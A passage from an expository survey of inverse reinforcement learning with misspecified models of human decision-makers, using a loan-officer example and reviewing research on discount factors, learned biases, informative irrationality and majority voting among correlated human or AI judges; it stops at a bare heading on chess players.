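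The Boltzmann model does much better. It meets the easier standard whenever the real demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. The frequencies can otherwise be anything, so their errors needn't follow the exponential formula. If the loan officer wants profit, approval is the best action for both older and younger applicants. The condition then holds for older applicants, because the officer approves 80% of them, but fails for younger applicants, because the officer approves only 40%.

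The Boltzmann model recovers the full ranking of policies only if nothing except the assumed β is wrong. The assumed β can be wrong by any amount, but the person's real β must be the same in every situation. An officer who is careful in the morning and careless in the afternoon violates this condition. A third common model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who gives up some reward to keep their choices varied. It too recovers the full ranking only if nothing except the weight on variety is wrong. Skalse and Abate judge it less robust than the Boltzmann model but more robust than the optimality model.

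### A discount factor that is nearly right

All three models fail both standards if the assumed discount factor is wrong, except in the trivial case where actions don't affect what happens next. They also fail if the machine incorrectly models how the demonstrator expects the world to respond. The discount factor is a practical worry because researchers often choose it rather arbitrarily, and published estimates for people vary widely.

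In 2023, Skalse and Abate suspected that this failure was mild. Their two standards count any difference as a failure, however small, and they thought that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a measure of partial error and proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking.

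The measure is called STARC distance. To compute it, one replaces each reward function with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, scales both results to the same size, and halves the distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are nearly unrelated and have a distance near 0.5. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the assumed discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

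For example, suppose the three officers' real discount factor is 0.9 but the machine assumes 0.8. Their records are identical, so the machine returns the same reward function for all three. But at 0.8, the first two officers' rewards favour waiting, which is worth 1.6 and 2.6, while the third's favour lending now, because waiting is worth only 0.6. The machine is therefore wrong about at least one of them. Using the officers' own discount factor of 0.9 to judge the result doesn't help, because the reward functions that the machine treats as equivalent then favour different choices in the same way.

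A closer guess at the discount factor doesn't remove the problem. If the machine assumes 0.89, a potential of −100 produces an officer who values opening the account at −90 and the later loan at 102. Waiting is worth 1.8 to this officer at a discount factor of 0.9, but 0.78 at 0.89.

Wrong beliefs about the world cause the same problem through redistribution. If 80% of borrowers repay, an officer who likes repayments and one who likes defaults both get an average of 0.4 per loan. If 90% repaid, the first would get 0.7 and the second −0.05. So a machine built on the wrong assumption that officers expect 90% to repay cannot tell whether the officer it observes would want to lend at that rate. Assuming rational expectations fails similarly when a loan officer underestimates how often younger borrowers repay.

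Skalse and Abate also considered small errors of any kind, and proved that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, two people can behave almost identically and have opposite rankings. An officer with a very slight preference for lending might approve 50.1% of applications, and one with a very slight preference against it 49.9%. A careless officer with strong preferences could produce the same record, and would lose more if the machine got those preferences wrong than someone close to indifference, who may lose little.

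### The case for better models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. A list of numbers, θ, describes the reward function, and the machine picks the θ that makes the record most likely. They measure the error in the machine's model of the person by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts exactly what the person does and grows as the predictions get worse. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ̃ and the true θ*.

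Their first result shows how large the error can be when actions vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any record, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one, but whose θ* is so far from θ̃ that the squared distance between them is more than half the largest possible.

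In their example, a person whose θ is close to 0, meaning they prefer low numbers, picks a number between 0 and 1. But the person overweights a tiny interval around one high number by a factor of a billion. The interval is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks from it, so the usual model is almost exactly right. If the record happens to contain a number from that interval, the machine infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the record.

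Their main result excludes these cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. It then has only one peak, so an action that has become less likely as a reward rises can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Under this assumption,

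E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*‖π̃)],

where π* is the person's policy and π̃ is the model's. The left side is an average over possible records, and the right side an average over the situations the person meets. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it applies to the squared distance, so a divergence 100 times smaller guarantees a distance only 10 times smaller.

For a wrong discount factor γ̃ in place of γ*, they prove that the divergence is at most

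2|A|R_max|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This shrinks to zero as γ̃ approaches γ*. They prove a similar bound for wrong beliefs about the world. The bounds can be very loose. For the officer who wants only profit, with two actions, rewards of at most 3 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula allows a divergence of 60. The actual divergence is about 0.004.

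The assumption can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They don't prove how often the assumption holds, and turn to experiments instead.

In the first set, simulated demonstrators crossed small grids containing lava. They could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal worth 3, and the machine had to infer the value of the goal. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and were too willing to head for the goal, while short-sighted ones were too willing to settle for the waypoint. The machine assumed they were all noisily optimal. On three different grids, whenever the divergence was small, the error in the inferred value was also small.

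The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engines and for players who had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people, pooled their flights and trained an imitator on them to stand in for the real human policy. The people generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gave the machine models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitator's play in varying proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitator's share grew, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

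This is encouraging evidence, but the test was easy. The machine had to find a single number, and it started with the information that the player wanted to land on the pad. Its successive models of the player also moved in a straight line towards the correct one, which researchers can't arrange when they don't know how people decide.

### How both results can be right

Hong and colleagues prove that the damage from a wrong discount factor shrinks as the error gets smaller, while Skalse and Abate prove that it does not always do so. Both proofs can be right because they start from different assumptions.

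| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| How many reward functions fit the data | Exactly one | Usually many |
| Which reward functions are possible | Those that θ can describe | All of them, unless stated otherwise |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank |
| What the guarantee must cover | The average record, under log-concavity | Every possible reward function |

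The savings account illustrates the first two rows. Suppose an analyst knows that lending now is worth 1 to the officer, opening the account is worth 0 and β is 1, but doesn't know y, the value of the later loan. The officer's real discount factor is 0.9, so the record shows that waiting is worth 0.8 more than lending now. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 solves 0.8y − 1 = 0.8 and gets 2.25, when the true value is 2. One who assumes 0.89 gets 2.02. A better discount factor gives a better estimate, as Hong and colleagues predict.

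If the analyst doesn't know what opening the account is worth, many combinations of the two values fit the record. The officers who love or hate opening accounts are possible again, and so is the reversal Skalse and Abate describe. Hong and colleagues set aside whether the data fix a unique reward because they regard that question as separate from misspecification. In this example the two are closely connected, because differences in reward that have no effect at the true discount factor matter at a wrong one.

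The choice of error measure also matters. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward function and its negative are very close but rank policies in opposite orders. Squared distance makes sense for the position of a landing pad, but less so for a reward function in general. A drawback of STARC distance is that it ignores how strongly a person feels, so it treats a reversal of two very weak preferences as a complete reversal.

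Skalse and Abate accept that their results describe the worst case, and that a single pair of reward functions can be enough to break a guarantee. Restricting the possible rewards might exclude such pairs. In an extreme case from their 2023 paper, people care about only one transition between situations, so the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best and getting it wrong does no harm.

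But a restriction helps only if the person's real values satisfy it. If the analyst assumes that opening accounts is worth 0 but the officer hates it, the machine will calculate that the later loan is worth 2 when it is worth 12. A better psychological model therefore helps an analyst who already knows roughly what form a person's values take, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the record.

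### The same gap in economics

Economists face this problem with dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options with later consequences. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of values that can be learned from behaviour. With |S| situations and |A| actions, the discount factor, rewards and beliefs together contain 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, while the policy provides only |S|(|A| − 1) known values. For ten situations and two actions, there are 211 unknowns and 10 known values.

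Economists usually reduce the ambiguity by taking the discount factor as given and assuming rational expectations and an anchor action. They care about the ambiguity that remains because they want to predict how people would behave under new conditions. Suppose half of the bank's account holders start leaving before they take out a loan, and the officer doesn't mind when they leave. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is now worth 0.9 to the officer who wants profit, 5.4 to the one who enjoys opening accounts and −3.6 to the one who hates it. The second officer will usually keep waiting, but the third will almost always lend at once.

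Other predictions are safe despite the ambiguity. If the bank pays a bonus worth 1 for lending immediately, lending now is worth 2 to every officer and waiting is still worth 1.8, so all three respond the same way. Rawat and Rust report proofs that whole classes of predictions are safe like this, even when the data don't determine the rewards.

The value assigned to the anchor action is sometimes easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Someone who has given up on a story gets nothing more from it, so the researchers set the value of stopping to zero. This let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones, and estimate what would happen if the publisher made the weaker episodes free. It is hard to think of an equally natural zero for a loan officer,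 who has to deal with every application.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to separate the shaping from the underlying reward. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. An imitation method failed completely, but a reward function learned with the shaping term separated out let the ant learn a new way to crawl. The proof that this method works assumes a world without chance and rewards that don't depend on the action taken. An officer who dislikes the act of refusing people would violate the second condition.

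### Mistakes about the person's circumstances

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans discuss practical ways a model of a person can go wrong. An analyst may be wrong about which actions were available. If a bank rule prevents a loan officer from lending to anyone under 21, a machine whose model omits the rule will infer that the officer dislikes these applicants. The analyst may also be wrong about what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which somebody attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an action treats the reflex as evidence of the pilot's values.

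Other mistakes concern what people know or remember. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A machine might infer that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them.

Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A fully rational person who thought the task worthwhile would do it on the first day, but Alice leaves it until the ninth.

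Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on Alice's behaviour with two models. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. As she waited, the extra data increasingly favoured the wrong conclusion that she didn't care about the task, and after six days the model gave that conclusion a very high probability. When she finished the task on the last day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as a lot of noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never led to a confident conclusion that she didn't care.

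A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what they value. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them correctly, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring it below 99%. Designers who choose by accuracy would then pick the first model. In terms of Hong and colleagues' bound, either c is very small here or log-concavity fails, since very different values predict nearly the same behaviour.

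One objection is that more detailed predictions should favour the right model, because a person who studies for an exam does so differently from a person who loves studying. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists expected language models that represented the grammatical structure of sentences to predict text better than models that treated it as a simple sequence of words, but they were wrong. The records may also omit the decisive day, as when a website logs months of someone reading course notes but has no record of the exam.

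### Several imperfect demonstrators and no planner

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a planner. For each demonstrator k, someone sets ε_k, the most reward the demonstrator could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour. The machine keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within their limit. All reward functions have the same total size, so that the losses are comparable.

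Adding a demonstrator can only remove candidate reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining set can come close to the right one even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires every badly wrong reward function to conflict with at least one demonstrator's limit, so the limits can't be too loose.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the others, so the best move at any shortcut was rare, which is the kind of case in which the Boltzmann model fails. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum-entropy method, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550.

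A second test used a small language model trained on five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the new method scored the correct answer above a near miss about 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The method depends on the declared limits. If the loan officer's true aim is profit, the officer earned 240 when 400 was possible, a loss of 40%. A bank that declares a loss of at most 10% will therefore rule out the true aim. If it declares 40%, profit remains possible, but so does a dislike of lending to young people, because the officer's record also looks reasonably good under that aim. Kim and colleagues assume that no limit is tight enough to exclude the true aim, but the bank cannot confirm this from the record.

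A reward function that gives every action the same value satisfies any set of limits, because all behaviour is optimal under it. To exclude it, Kim and colleagues also ask for a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse than the demonstrators' behaviour, and choose the reward function that puts the most distance between the two. When nobody knows the right limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on a validation test. For the loan officer, that test would need a measure of good lending.

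## Simulated decision-makers with known errors

A bank that infers its loan officer's values has nothing to check the answer against. Researchers avoid this problem by simulating the decision-maker. They write a reward function, build a bias into the planner, let the planner produce a record of decisions, and give only that record to the method they are testing. Then they compare the inferred reward function with the one they wrote.

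### Walkers who give in to temptation

Evans and colleagues simulated people with hyperbolic discounting, who walked through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut shop is worth 10 and a vegetarian café is worth 24. The shop is three steps from the start, and the café is two steps further along the same street.

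| Where the walker is | Value of the doughnuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 24/6 = 4 |
| At the door of the shop | 10/1 = 10 | 24/3 = 8 |

A "naive" walker, who expects to keep the same preferences all the way, sets out for the café but ends up eating doughnuts. A "sophisticated" walker foresees this. If a seven-step detour avoids the doughnut shop, the café is worth 24/8 = 3 by that route, which is still more than 2.5, so the sophisticated walker takes the detour.

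Both walkers choose by the Boltzmann formula, using the expected value of an action a in situation s at delay d:

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′,a′,d+1)].

Here U is the undiscounted value, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the walker expects to take there. The two walkers differ only in how they predict a′. The naive walker uses a delay of d + 1, so it predicts the action it prefers today. The sophisticated walker uses a delay of zero, so it predicts the action it will prefer when it reaches s′.

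The program infers preferences by comparing many possible walkers, each with its own values, beliefs about which places are open, type of discounting, impatience and noisiness. It raises the probability of those who would have taken the observed path. In the example, a naive walker who heads for the café must value it at more than 15, and one who then gives in to the doughnuts must value the café at less than 30. An observer who recorded only the meal would conclude that the walker prefers doughnuts.

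These walkers had known preferences, but Evans and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the program's inferences seemed reasonable, so they showed people the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Other people, who saw the paths without this background, favoured simpler explanations, such as the walker not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, and so did the program. Temptation is less likely because it explains the path only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, like the one from 15 to 30.

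In the last experiment, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred the opposite. The margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a weak standard, and Evans and colleagues name finding a better one as a priority. The researchers also chose to treat the undiscounted value as the walker's real preference, and no path through the grid could confirm that choice.

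### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to give their program a formula for the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner from behaviour.

The demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that gave or took away reward. They sometimes moved sideways by accident. The six kinds of demonstrator were optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic (planning only a few steps ahead), overconfident (underestimating the chance of an accident) and underconfident. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in total.

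The machine's model of the planner was a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate a standard planning calculation that works out each square's value from its neighbours. The network takes a map and a reward for every square and returns a policy. It can learn a biased way of planning through training. To infer what the demonstrator wants, the researchers can hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

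Because of the impossibility theorem, this approach needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar grids. They then tried two ways of supplying the rest:

- **Known rewards.** The researchers gave the machine the true rewards for 7,000 grids. It learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards on another 1,000.
- **A near-optimal start.** The machine got no true rewards, but the researchers assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network on 7,000 simulated optimal policies, and then adjusted planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator.

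For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner and then kept it fixed. They scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table gives the average over all twelve demonstrators, the results for two of them, and how often each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's next move. The method in the last row uses an exact calculation instead of the network and assumes that the demonstrator is almost optimal.

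| Method | Reward, average | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Reward, Boltzmann demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
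| Exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

The learned planners did best on average, largely because they never failed badly. Assuming an optimal demonstrator worked well unless the demonstrator was noisy. Known rewards helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. The method that used them earned over 98% of the attainable reward in that case, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption.

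### Good predictions from useless rewards

The method without a near-optimal start earned almost no reward, but it predicted behaviour best for at least nine of the twelve demonstrators. To test prediction, the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards in place, then used each method's planner and inferred rewards to predict the demonstrator's moves.

This is possible because training checks only whether the planner and the rewards together produce the right moves. Suppose the planner comes to treat a reward of −5 as attractive. If the inferred rewards then put −5 on the square the demonstrator likes best, every prediction will be right. Many other combinations of planner and rewards would work equally well. Moving the walls doesn't reveal the problem, because the same planner still interprets the rewards. The problem appears when someone gives the rewards to an ordinary planner, which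 chooses moves that lead to high rewards. Here the ordinary planner scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, so the inferred rewards seem to have been no use to it.

The exact planner, by contrast, recovered 98.1% of an optimal demonstrator's reward but predicted only 25.7% of the moves, when guessing among the five available moves would get 20%. Many squares have several equally good moves, which limits the accuracy of every method. Even so, a designer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worst values over the exact planner, which had the best.

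The near-optimal start helps because the network begins as a planner for which higher rewards mean better outcomes, and later training seems to leave this mostly intact. The result depends on the assumption that people roughly achieve what they want, which was true of these demonstrators because the researchers built them that way.

### The cost of an approximate planner

For the optimal demonstrator, the learned planners earned between 86% and 89% of the attainable reward, about ten percentage points less than the exact planner. The exact planner also earned more on all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though its model of them was wrong, because the network lost more through imprecise planning than it gained by learning the bias. With the overconfident demonstrator, for example, the exact planner earned 97.5%, while the learned planners earned 82.1% and 86.7%.

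Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well here because a biased walker who eventually reaches the best square still reveals that square's location, and a machine can then go there and stay. If they are right, this was an easy test of handling systematic bias, and a task in which the bias kept people from ever reaching what they wanted would be harder.

Shah and colleagues expected learned planners to improve as the networks did. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead removed the planner and trained a network on pairs of policies and known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. The loss Shah and colleagues measured is therefore no longer a general obstacle when known rewards are available.

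Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it down at a target, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the target. Ordinary imitation got no closer to the goal. The new method covered 82% of the distance on average, compared with 90% for a machine trained on the true rewards.

In other demonstrations, the arm reached for the wrong place in a consistent way, at the extreme for the target's mirror image. The network learned to undo this error almost completely. It had more trouble with demonstrations full of random moves, which contain less information about the target. With enough examples of the right answer, then, a consistent error of any size can be easier to correct than noise, whereas in an ordinary record noise is easier to correct.

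The method needs many of those examples. On a harder version of the pick-up task, it covered 78% of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 scored situations each, but only 2% after 80 tasks with 100 each. The demonstrators must also behave the same way in deployment as in training. The simulator supplied the scores, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe working with estimated rewards as an open problem.

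### When a mistake is more informative than a good decision

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows exactly how the irrational person errs.

In one simulated grid, a walker can go around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, or take a smaller reward nearby. An optimal walker always goes for the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0, so an observer can't tell from the path which value the smaller one has. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. An observer who knows about this short horizon can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from the path.

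Noise can be informative for a similar reason. An optimal loan officer approves every loan that is worth more than refusal, so the approvals don't show how much more each loan is worth. A Boltzmann-rational officer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the rate of mistakes shows how strongly the officer prefers one option to the other. Chan and colleagues proved that in some two-action problems, optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it exactly. But the observer has to know β, which the officer's choices alone do not reveal.

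They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in small random environments. With enough data, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses was more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. This shows that irrationality can help, but not that people's actual biases are strong or weak enough to do so. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the observer about half the information needed to tell them apart. A driver who planned seven steps ahead gave almost none, because they merged in much the same way whatever the reward.

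The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann rationality but the demonstrator had some other bias, the inferences could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. For example, when a short-sighted walker takes a small nearby reward, this observer infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging for psychologists, who may be able to identify a type of bias without measuring it precisely in each person.

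### Inattention, learning and misread evidence

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who overlook some of the objects on the road. They treated the drivers' goals as known and inferred which objects the drivers tended to ignore. In a simple grid, they could recover a tendency to ignore ice or traffic cones fairly well, but had more trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the drivers usually paid attention to it despite the bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour. A bias may therefore be hardest to detect in situations where acting on it would be most dangerous.

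Banerjee and colleagues then placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, and recovered their biases from about 12 minutes of driving each. They also tried to use standard IRL to explain one inattentive driver in the grid, letting the method add a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting model behaved much more noisily than the driver and avoided an ice patch that the driver often crossed. So a false reward cannot always explain a bias, at least when the analyst allows only a few kinds of reward.

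Some errors fade as a person learns. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyzed this case mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss per decision shrinks to zero, it works to assume that the learner's most recent action is the best one. But they proved that no method can then guarantee finding out how much better that action is than the alternatives. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann-rational choices with a known β, the observer can recover these differences from how often the learner takes each action. As in Chan and colleagues' work, the mistakes that persist provide information that perfect choices would not.

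Other errors last because they distort the evidence a person learns from. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated people who repeatedly choose among options that either succeed or fail. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but the person fails to notice a quarter of the successes. The person then learns the same thing as an accurate observer of an option that succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that the two cases produce the same pattern of choices, however long anyone watches. Three classifiers, one of them an estimate of the best possible rule, distinguished the two cases with 50% accuracy, the same as chance.

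Biechy and colleagues had more success with confirmation bias, in which a person dismisses bad results from an option they already believe in. When the experimenter made the favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased learner soon gave up on it, while a biased one kept choosing it. An observer could tell the two apart about 95% of the time after 16 forced failures in a row, or after 27 rounds if the learner could choose freely. The same test can fail for people who overlook a fixed share of successes. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating results should be prohibited outside the simulation, and that real users would probably lose patience well before the sixteenth failure.

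In all the studies above, somebody wrote the decision-maker's planner by hand or as a formula. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used language models instead. They instructed the models to give different weights to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, then had them play three games about shared resources. A program inferred each model's preferences together with its limits, such as short-sighted planning. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, with exceptions that varied by model and game. Using language models is closer to the human case because nobody designed the errors, but it weakens the test because, when an inferred preference doesn't match the instruction, the inference may be wrong or the model may never have adopted the preference.

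### From simulated people to real ones

Chan and colleagues simulated decision-makers because researchers can't assign biases to real people, who have several at once, including some that nobody has discovered. Researchers also can't score the results of a test on people, because they don't know a person's true reward function, and people's own reports of it may be biased too. A simulation removes both difficulties by assuming that the person has a fixed reward function and a bias that the researchers can write down.

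A method can also find a bias that isn't there. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examines a standard model of learning in which each new result moves a person's estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward that result. A sensible learner relies less on each new result as evidence accumulates, and so switches between options less often. People who dismiss bad news also switch less often. When researchers fit the standard model to simulated sensible learners, it can explain the low rate of switching only as this bias. Researchers can see that this is wrong in a simulation, but with human data they might publish it as a finding about people.

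More data on real choices would improve predictions. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a study of people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, in which a neural network predicted decisions better than any existing psychological theory. But Shah and colleagues' best predictor yielded the least useful rewards, so a network like this could predict choices very accurately without showing which ones were mistakes. Ho and Griffiths also note that psychologists have identified many biases but find it hard to say which will dominate in a new situation.

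The most successful methods learn a person's errors from tasks with known rewards and then correct for them in other tasks. For example, a bank could have its loan officer play a game for money, where it can fairly safely assume that the officer wants to win, and measure the officer's mistakes. To correct for those mistakes in loan decisions, the bank would have to assume that the officer makes the same ones there. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their simulated demonstrators, however, planned in the same way on every grid.

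## Copying many imperfect people: when their errors cancel and when they do not

A bank with many loan officers could train a machine to copy all of them and rely on their mistakes to cancel out, which is simpler than modelling how each officer errs. Whether this works depends on how often the officers make the same mistake.

### Fifteen loan officers

Suppose every application has a right decision, and each of fifteen officers makes it 70% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, meaning that an officer is no more likely to get an application wrong when a colleague does. If all fifteen decided every application and the bank followed the majority, the bank would be right about 95% of the time.

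A machine that imitates the officers perfectly is right only 70% of the time, like an officer picked at random. With enough data, it learns what proportion of officers would approve each application, and it approves at random in that proportion. It reaches 95% only if it always takes the most common decision instead. Banks rarely have fifteen officers decide the same application, so the machine would also have to treat decisions about similar applicants as votes on the same question.

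Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century, states that a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more independent voters join, provided that each is right more than half the time. The margin matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right as

1/(1 + (q/p)^d),

where p is each voter's accuracy, q is 1 − p and d is the margin in votes. When the fifteen officers split 11 to 4, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. When they split 8 to 7, it is right 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one officer.

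The officers may instead share a blind spot. Suppose all of them are wrong on the same 20% of applications, and their mistakes on the remaining applications are independent. To be right 70% of the time overall, each officer must get 87.5% of the remaining applications right.

| Number of officers | Majority's accuracy if all mistakes are independent | Majority's accuracy if all are wrong on the same 20% |
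|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Majority voting removes independent mistakes but keeps shared ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general result: as the number of voters grows, the proportion of wrong majority decisions approaches the proportion of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The voters needn't be unanimous in those cases. If each officer wrongly refuses 60% of applicants of some kind, a large enough group deciding by majority will refuse nearly all of them.

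A majority vote can amplify the bias of the first section's loan officer, who approved 80% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones. If fifteen officers independently decide at these rates, their majority approves 99.6% of older applicants and 21% of younger ones. Suppose the right decision is to approve everyone and the two age groups are the same size. The majority is right about 60% of the time, the same as one officer, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 78.

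### How much error people and machines share

*Odds Law* expresses shared error as an effective number of voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the actual number of voters and γ is the correlation between any two voters' mistakes. The effective number never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

This number measures how much the share of votes varies from case to case, not accuracy. The fifteen officers with the blind spot count as only 1.6 independent voters by this formula, yet their majority is right more often than that of three independent officers would be. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews the theory, reports that no single number can summarise the effect of correlation without further assumptions. It also describes Ladha's 1992 finding that groups that err in opposite directions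 can do better together than independent voters, even if some of them are poorly informed. A bank might therefore gain by pooling the decisions of a strict branch and a lenient one.

Researchers have recently measured shared error in panels of language models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that the majority vote of three models giving trading signals was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority should have been right 64.9% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers models that are each right 80% of the time. At the correlations it measured between models from different families, even an infinitely large committee would keep between 21% and 90% of a single model's error.

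Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accounts for this by simulating judges who find the same questions hard but otherwise vote independently, then comparing their majority vote with that of the real judges.

All such comparisons require knowing the right answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), for example, measures shared error on a set of cases with trusted labels. A bank without such labels can see that its officers agree, but not whether they are all right or all wrong.

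### Chess players and their imitator

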